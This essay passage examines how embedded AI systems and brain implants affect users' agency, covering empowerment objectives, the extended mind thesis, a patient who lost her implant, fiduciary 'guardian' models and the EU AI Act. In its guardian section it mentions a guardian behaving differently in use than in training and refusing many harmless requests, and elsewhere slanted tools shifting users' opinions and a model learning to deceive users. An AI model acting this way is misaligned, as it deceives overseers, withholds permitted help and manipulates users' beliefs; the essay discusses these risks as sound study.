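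The choice of definition affects what an interviewer would look for. If Rachel's robotic hand pounds the table when she did not mean it to, questions about control will reveal the problem. But the same questions may not reveal that a change of voltage has altered a man's intentions if he carries them all out smoothly. Schönau and colleagues themselves point out that someone may act out of character without recognising it, and that people's experience of their own agency can differ from what others observe.

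Richter's order therefore seems better for devices that can change what people want, while Schönau and colleagues' questions suit prostheses that carry out what people already want. Richter regards their questionnaire as a step in the right direction and doesn't offer a rival. The questionnaire is only an outline, and Schönau and colleagues say researchers would have to adapt it to each device and group of patients.

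### Empowerment as an objective for machines

Some engineers have tried to protect people's control without working out what they want. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*:

empowerment in situation *s* = max over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *S′* | *s*)

Here *A* is the person's action, *S′* is the state of the world some time later, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(*a*) the person could use to choose among the available actions. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

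Suppose a woman who speaks through an implant is answering an invitation. Her menu has four replies: "yes," "yes, but I'll be late," "no," and "no, but another day."

| How the device behaves | What she can determine | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| It sends the reply she picks | Which of 4 replies goes out | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| It gets yes or no right, but picks at random between the two versions | Yes or no | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
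| It always sends the reply it predicts she will like best | Nothing | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| It also lets her choose one of four tones | Which of 16 messages goes out | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |

In the second row, all four replies can still occur, but she controls only part of the result. In the third, she might be fully satisfied and still have no empowerment. This makes the measure attractive for embedded systems, because a device that maximised it would not score higher by making her easier to please.

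*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of empowerment, a person's control over the environment, into a method of assistance. The machine tries to increase that control instead of guessing the person's goal. Empowerment is hard to estimate in complicated settings, and much of the later work has tried to make estimating it practical.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested a newer method in a cooking game. A program that imitated human players prepared dishes while an assistant moved the ingredients around.

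| Kitchen | Empowerment (new method) | Guessing the player's goals | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, the new method scored highest in all three kitchens. But the methods it was compared with were weak, since random moves did about as well as guessing the player's goals in two kitchens and much better in the third.

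Myers and colleagues measure *effective* empowerment, which depends on how a person actually chooses rather than on the best possible way of choosing. This makes empowerment easier to estimate, but it has the odd consequence that an embedded system could raise a person's score by making her indecisive. Someone who always declines invitations, for example, has no effective empowerment in that situation because her choice is completely predictable.

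Real people did take part in a study by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to help programmers as follows:

1. They took programs that were already complete and cut each one off at a random point.
2. Another language model estimated how predictable the rest of the program was.
3. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the next step became hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer.

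Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the one trained for empowerment. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208 versus 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.08% versus 6.18%). They also deleted less of what they accepted, an average of 9.56 characters per suggestion versus 12.91.

Its suggestions were only about half as long, which may explain part of the result. In tests with simulated programmers, however, simply limiting an ordinary assistant to short suggestions produced fewer correct programs. Stopping at a decision seems a good rule for email too, where a tool could complete the phrase "Thank you for" but leave the reason to the writer. But what is predictable for most people may be a real decision for someone unusual. The study also did not test whether the assistant changed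 how the programmers thought the problem should be solved.

Empowering one person can also reduce another's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that moved boxes around simulated grids to help one user. These assistants reduced a bystander's influence in 27 to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. An office scheduling assistant could have a similar effect if it kept reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager.

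Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the information measure has no clear connection with achieving goals. They would score a person's power by the chance of attaining each goal the person might have. Leaving aside a discount for delay, their preferred version is:

power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining each possible goal)²

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable control. The device that muddles the two versions of yes and no gives the woman a one-in-two chance of sending any exact reply she wants, so it scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The device that ignores her also scores 0 bits, because it achieves one of the four goals with certainty and the others never. The equal scores seem wrong, since the muddling device at least lets her decide whether to go. If designers add "some kind of yes" and "some kind of no" to the list of goals,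 the muddling device scores 1.58 bits and the device that ignores her scores 1. The result therefore depends on which goals the designers list, even though the method is meant to avoid assuming what people want.

### More options and better wishes

Having more options doesn't necessarily make a person's wishes better formed. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple with a child can't choose holidays as freely as before, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Signing a self-binding directive for mania also removes options, yet it may be among the most autonomous things a person does.

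A brain stimulator that maximised empowerment would probably have kept the Dutch patient manic but mobile even if he had chosen the nursing home, because its calculation would not have included his preference.

A person can also keep every option but lose the ability to choose well among them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead them about the facts, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position. In each case the person could still support or oppose the plan, so the number of outcomes open to them would not change.

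For the same reason, *Constructive Alignment* argues that a measure of empowerment would have to cover more than the outside world, including how a system affects people's beliefs and preferences and whether they can still develop in different directions. That seems right, but counting the opinions a person could come to hold is much harder than counting the replies on a menu. A person whom a device could talk into anything would also score well on such a count. Empowerment is therefore more useful as a safeguard against closing off options than as a system's only goal.

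### Controls that let people change course

A more modest approach is to give people practical ways to reverse or question what a system has done. The most obvious is an off switch. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues said that patients in some trials can switch from adaptive to constant stimulation at any time, and thought this greatly reduced concerns about control. The passphrase that Kunz and colleagues tested similarly lets the user of a speech prosthesis choose when decoding starts.

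Not everyone wants more control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most patients with constant stimulation preferred clinicians to be mainly in charge of the settings. A switch also helps only once somebody has noticed a change. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients could name someone close to them to help with adjustments or seek care. Another researcher in the interviews wanted a button that doctors could press remotely in an emergency, but recognised that this would give a doctor control of the device.

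Undo is easy to build, and the programmers' deletions show that people take back part of what they accept. But deleting a sentence does not remove the idea from the writer's mind. Writers who used slanted tools could delete anything they liked, and their opinions still shifted. Undo is even weaker in conversation. Schönau and colleagues imagine Armando, who decides to invite a friend to watch television, but whose implant tells the friend to leave. Armando quickly selects "error", but the friend is still a little hurt. For writing, a more useful version of undo would restore the draft from before the first suggestion, so that the writer could compare it with the current draft and see how far the argument had moved.

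Delaying suggestions would give people time to form a view before reading one. Yin and colleagues found that suggestions during writing influenced the text, and the programmers preferred an assistant that interrupted less. Both findings give some reason to expect delay to work, but neither study tested it. Researchers could test it by showing the same suggestions to some writers immediately and to others only after they had finished a paragraph, then comparing their opinions. Even if delay worked, it could not reveal whether earlier sessions had shaped that first paragraph. It would also be useless for an implant that has to stop a seizure.

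Turning the device off for a while can reveal effects that depend on it, such as the passion for Johnny Cash, but changes of opinion may not fully reverse. Most of the shift that Velez and colleagues measured after one session with a slanted chatbot lasted three weeks, so someone who took a break that long might still hold the changed opinion and think of it as their own. A break can also mislead if a patient's symptoms return. People who depend on a speech prosthesis would be unable to talk during a break, but they could turn off suggested replies for a few weeks and keep the decoder.

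Logs could record what a system contributed, including the suggestions a person rejected. They would help people who forget which ideas came from a machine, as some of Zindulka and colleagues' participants did. But logs also create privacy and legal risks. Muñoz and colleagues found that 91% of the researchers they interviewed were concerned about the privacy and security of brain data, and one wondered whether recordings could become evidence in lawsuits.

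Even a complete log would record only what happened. It could show Cora that her stimulator raised the current during the funeral and that she did not cry. To judge whether she would have cried without the stimulation, she would have to rely on what she and her friends remember of how she used to grieve.

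## Whether the system is part of the person or acts for them

After years with her implant, Cora might say she stayed calm at the funeral without thinking that a machine had acted on her, just as people say they remembered a name without crediting a part of the brain. Logs, off switches and undo buttons are useful because the person and the system are separate, so one can check the other. If the implant has become part of Cora, tampering with it may be close to injuring her. If it is more like a lawyer who acts for her, it should be loyal to her.

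### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. On this view the notebook is literally part of his mind. They think the obvious differences are shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory through drink or surgery. Otto has to read the address, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its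 memories displayed in front of its eyes, and we would still say it remembers.

They don't think everything a person looks up is part of the mind. Otto's case has four features that make it convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

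Clark and Chalmers are confident that the first three matter but unsure about the fourth, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

The fourth condition, past acceptance, matters a great deal for embedded systems. Otto wrote the address himself, but a writing tool that proposes an argument gives its user something new. If past acceptance isn't required, a company could give Otto a belief by adding a line to a file he always trusts. But requiring it would mean that most of what a language model generates can't be part of a user's mind when it first appears, however much the user relies on the model. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer.

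### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a calculation, but the pencil doesn't do any of the thinking. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them.

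Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet it can be part of a system that does, so we should judge the notebook by its role in the whole system. This answers the joke about the pencil, but it doesn't show that Otto's notebook plays the same role as a memory. Human memories change one another and come to mind unprompted, while an address in the notebook stays as it is until Otto turns to the page.

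The objection applies to implants too. An electrode is not part of someone's mind just because it is inside the skull, any more than a surgical clip is. A hippocampal prosthesis that replaced damaged tissue would more plausibly be part of the mind, because it would carry out one of the steps in forming a memory. A stimulator that makes its user cheerful may influence nearly every thought without carrying out any step of thinking.

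People who side with Adams and Aizawa can still regard tampering with a device as very serious. Stealing a blind man's cane is much worse than stealing an umbrella, and we can see this without deciding whether the cane is part of him. The wrong depends mostly on how much a person relies on the device, and for what.

### Parts that work for someone else

A writing tool designed to keep people subscribed could still meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions for being part of a user's mind. They allow other people to qualify, and other people have aims of their own. One of their examples is a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. Suppose the kitchen has ordered too much sea bass, and the waiter tells the customer, "You loved it last time." The customer may still trust the waiter completely, rely on him and find him there every Friday, which Clark and Chalmers say matters most.

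A system could therefore be part of a person and still work against that person's interests. The conditions for being part of a person concern only how the person treats the system. One of them is automatic trust, which a skilful manipulator would be good at winning.

The condition of automatic trust also conflicts with the usual advice to check what AI systems produce. A user who follows this advice keeps the tool outside the mind, as something to consult. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed gradually stopped reading suggestions to the end before accepting them. That writer came closer to treating the tool as Otto treats his notebook, and was more exposed to its slant as a result.

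| Condition | Otto's notebook | Seizure-warning implant | Writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| He or she rarely acts without it | Yes | Depends on the patient | Only for some kinds of writing |
| Easy to consult | Yes | Yes, while it works | Yes |
| Automatic trust | Yes | Some patients ignore it | Some users stop checking |
| Accepted in the past | Yes | No, each warning is new | No, most suggestions are new |

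A company can also change its tool. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto can have beliefs in his notebook even though someone could tamper with it, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. But a software company may replace the model behind its suggestions several times a year. If the tool were part of its users' minds, every update would resemble an operation on them, even one that removed a political slant. It seems more sensible to say that something rewritten so often by its maker, whether software or a notebook, is a poor candidate for being part of anyone.

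*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) uses the word "midtended" for processes between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes that bring in things outside the body. Writing with autocomplete fits this category well. A woman starts a sentence, the program supplies an idea she hadn't had, and she rewrites it until it sounds like her. She didn't look the idea up, as Otto would, but she didn't quite think of it either. Calling this process midtended doesn't settle what the program should have been trying to do.

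### The woman who lost her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, felt that a device had become part of her. The New Yorker feature *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how she joined the first human trial of a seizure-warning system in 2010, when she was 49. She had been having a seizure about once a week, without warning. During one, she had fallen down some stairs and broken her jaw.

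Surgeons placed a strip of electrodes on the surface of her brain and connected it to a transmitter in her chest. After recording about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers adjusted an algorithm to recognise the activity that came before them. A hand-held unit then showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take medication. She stopped having seizures. The device never stimulated her brain, so any change it made in her came through warnings she could act on.

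"We became one," Leggett said of the device. With it, she could drive and trusted her own decisions. Then its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. The Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she tried to buy the implant and that her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. Surgeons removed it in 2013. Her seizures came back, and years later she still said she had lost a part of herself.

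Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, drew on interviews with Leggett over six years. They report lasting trauma linked to what they call "agential discontinuity". The device had given her new abilities to act, and removing it took them away. They see this as potential evidence that a patient's rights were infringed. Ienca has compared removing such an implant without consent to removing an organ, and thinks only medical necessity could justify it.

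Her case shows how serious the loss can be, but it is weak evidence that the device was literally part of her. She lost the warnings on the same day as the implant, and the return of weekly seizures would devastate anyone. Her words describe how the device felt to her, which is what the interviewers wanted to know. People also call a dead spouse a part of themselves without meaning it literally.

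Other patients in the trial reacted very differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Four felt more in control with the device. One ignored its signals and said it was not an integral part of them. Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial in her early twenties, hated hers. She had thought of her epilepsy as something that briefly interrupted her life, but the light kept flashing because the system was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She became depressed. AFP's *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'* (2023) reports that she felt there was "somebody in my head" who was not her, and that she was relieved when the device came out.

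Nobody could have predicted from the device's design which patient would feel merged with it and which would feel invaded by it. Any right to keep an implant should therefore belong to the patient and include the right to have it removed. Galvin's case also shows that accurate information can harm the person who receives it, because her device had not misread her and its warnings did not serve anyone else's interests.

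### What a right to keep a device would protect

To keep what she valued, Leggett needed somebody to maintain her implant. The battery lasted about three years, and with NeuroVista gone nobody would have dealt with a broken lead or an infection. If tampering with a device is like injury, the obvious remedy is to forbid it without consent, but that would have done little for her, because even if a surgeon had respected her wishes and left the implant in, it would soon have stopped working.

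An implant differs from an organ such as a kidney because it depends on its manufacturer staying in business. Before the first operation, regulators could require the company to set aside enough money to support its patients if it fails, and to deposit the designs and software with someone who could take over. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. This question matters in practice because a patient who owns the hardware may still be unable to get anyone to repair the software.

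Gilbert, Ienca and Cook also cite the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects physical and mental integrity. The Charter did not apply to an American company's trial in Australia, so it supports their view of what the law should protect but does not show that NeuroVista broke the law.

If the extended mind thesis is right, such protection would reach well beyond implants. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains that, on this view, objects outside the body can realise beliefs, desires and memories. A right to mental integrity might then cover Otto's notebook, or a phone used in the same way. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. By asking how much the owner depended on what was lost, a court could accept this for someone with dementia without treating every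 phone theft as an assault.

Treating a system as part of the person protects it from outsiders, but gives its user no way to complain about what it does. If a slanted memory aid had become part of a man's mind, correcting it without his consent would be tampering, and he might refuse consent because he trusted it.

### A system with a lawyer's duties

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany instead treat the system as an agent acting for the user. They want AI models that interpret brain signals to meet three duties of a *fiduciary*, someone the law requires to act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them with something important. Loyalty means avoiding conflicts of interest and telling the user about anything that might compromise the service. Care means competent design and testing, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality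 means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

They would build these duties into the software by adding a second model, which they call a guardian:

1. The main model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action, such as moving a robotic arm or sending data to a company.
2. The guardian checks the proposal against written rules based on the three duties.
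3. It allows the action, blocks it or redirects it.

A restricted computing environment would also keep the main model from accessing data it had no permission to use. The restrictions have to cover the hardware too, because a device may contain chips from several suppliers, and one bad component could leak brain data or distort the output.

In the paper's example, a paralysed man uses a robotic arm. His brain may show signs of preparing to reach before he is aware of wanting to. The main model could start the movement at once, and would then look fast and accurate. The guardian would let the arm become more responsive but not move until he consciously intends to reach. This is a good rule, though the guardian would have to infer the conscious intention from the same noisy signals, and the man couldn't check how it did so.

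They suggest training the guardian partly on human feedback. Experts in ethics, medicine and law would judge its decisions in simulated cases, such as an advertiser asking for a user's brain recordings. It could also infer principles by observing how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it can't break a simple rule, such as a ban on sharing raw recordings.

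| Duty | In the software and its testing | In the law they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Block actions that serve a third party at the user's expense | No use of brain data against the consumer's best interests |
| Care | Try to trick the system, and monitor it for gradual drift | Security, tests for manipulation and continuous monitoring |
| Confidentiality | Encrypt data and limit what the models can send | Share data only for the consumer's benefit and with explicit consent |

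The proposed law puts these duties on the business that handles the data. This is sensible because a model can't pay damages or lose a licence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would add independent review boards and company committees that examine products before release. A separate trust could hold the brain data, so that a company in financial trouble couldn't simply sell it.

They acknowledge that the guardian may fail. It could learn to satisfy the experts in training but behave differently in use, or refuse so many harmless requests that the device became useless. It might also overrule a user who had decided to share his recordings with a researcher it rated as untrustworthy. In such cases, they recommend that it warn him and suggest safer options, or pause if he seems confused, and then let him decide.

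### Loyal to which interests?

A fiduciary usually serves interests it didn't create. A financial adviser has no part in why his client wants her pension to grow, so a court can compare what he did with what would have been good for her. A stimulator that managed her pension and changed how much she cares about her old age would also be changing what she wants from the pension.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that it is hard to define a user's best interests without restricting the user's autonomy. They suggest combining fiduciary duties with a power for the user to overrule the system. But if the system has shaped the user's judgement, her decision whether to overrule it may reflect that influence. Relying on experts' judgements avoids this problem only by giving more weight to what doctors and lawyers think is good for her.

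Their check for drift has the same weakness. The system would regularly compare what it decodes from unconscious brain activity with what the user consciously intends or does, and recalibrate if they differed. This would detect a model that predicts its user wrongly, but not one whose predictions had improved because the user had changed to fit them, as may have happened with the email tool that kept suggesting "Best".

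A company can fulfil some duties without a full account of the user's interests. For example, it can obey a rule against taking money to steer her towards a brand of coffee without knowing which coffee is best for her. Similarly, courts forbid trustees to buy the trust's property for themselves, so that nobody has to work out whether the sale was fair. Rules like this would prevent much of the deliberate manipulation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues fear. They would also cover less obvious conflicts of interest, such as when a company that charges by the month benefits from users becoming more dependent.

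These rules do not help when nobody gains. A drafting tool that slowly makes a man's messages to his sister cooler may earn its maker nothing extra. To recognise the change as a failure of care, the guardian would need to know that he wanted to stay close to her. It would have to learn this from something the tool had not influenced, such as a note he wrote before he began using it. It should not learn what is good for him from the ratings that trained the tool. The note couldn't show why he had changed, so a loyal guardian could at most show it to him and ask him about the change.

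### What the law covered in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant binding rule. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Playing with the Brain*, notes that its ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text. For the ban to apply:

- the system must use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
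- their objective or effect must be to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision
- the person must make a decision that they would not otherwise have made
- the result must be significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it

The Act's introductory notes, known as recitals, help courts interpret it. The European Commission's *Recital 29* says machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person perceives. It covers both techniques people don't notice and those they notice but can't resist. It also says the provider need not intend to cause significant harm.

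The ban could therefore cover some unintended manipulation, such as a model that learns in training to deceive its users into dangerous choices. Companies might dispute whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if nobody planned it, but their opponents could point to the word "effect".

A gradual change of preferences is much less likely to fall under the ban. The text suggestions in the experiments were visible, so they were not subliminal in the ordinary sense. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert and also require a causal link. It would be hard to prove that one suggestion among thousands caused a particular decision. Even hidden instructions to favour standardized tests might fall outside the ban, because a small shift of opinion is not obviously a significant harm.

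The ban is less likely to apply to medical devices, because the recital says it should not affect lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent. *Recital 29*, an independent reproduction of the text, confirms that this wording is unchanged since the Act was adopted. A patient who agrees to brain stimulation and slowly comes to want a different life would have to rely on medical law. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the Act's rules for high-risk systems to cover brain interfaces that use large AI models. However, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that the EU postponed those rules in 2026.

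Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* that the AI Act and European data protection law both overlook how a language model interprets brain signals. A pattern linked to frustration might mean that a patient needs help, wants to do something else or is in pain. The model selects one of these interpretations, and a rule about who may see the recording doesn't govern that selection.

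In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They recommended that governments protect mental integrity and freedom of thought, and regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Governments could use the recommendation to address slow and unintended changes, since these aims apply whether or not anyone intended the changes. But it isn't binding, so a user can't sue a company under it, and it probably wouldn't cover an email tool that never records or affects the nervous system directly.

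Chile was the first country to put protection of this kind, often called *neurorights*, into its constitution. Since 2021 the constitution has required science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and required lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator's headset. That case was about data, but a Chilean court could also decide that a device violated its user's mental integrity by gradually changing what the user cared about, even by accident. The constitution doesn't specify how much change would count as a violation. California's law protects neural data as sensitive personal information but doesn't cover a device's effects on its user's preferences.

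Before the EU finished its Act, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed that the ban should cover manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour, but the final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. Enforcing a broader ban would require a way to tell manipulation from the ordinary effects of reading, treatment or conversation, as well as evidence that few users could gather. Regulators could require the makers of popular writing tools to compare users with and without suggestions and publish the results. Nobody could make that comparison for a patient with the only implant of its kind, so her clinicians would have to rely on what she and the people around her said before the operation.
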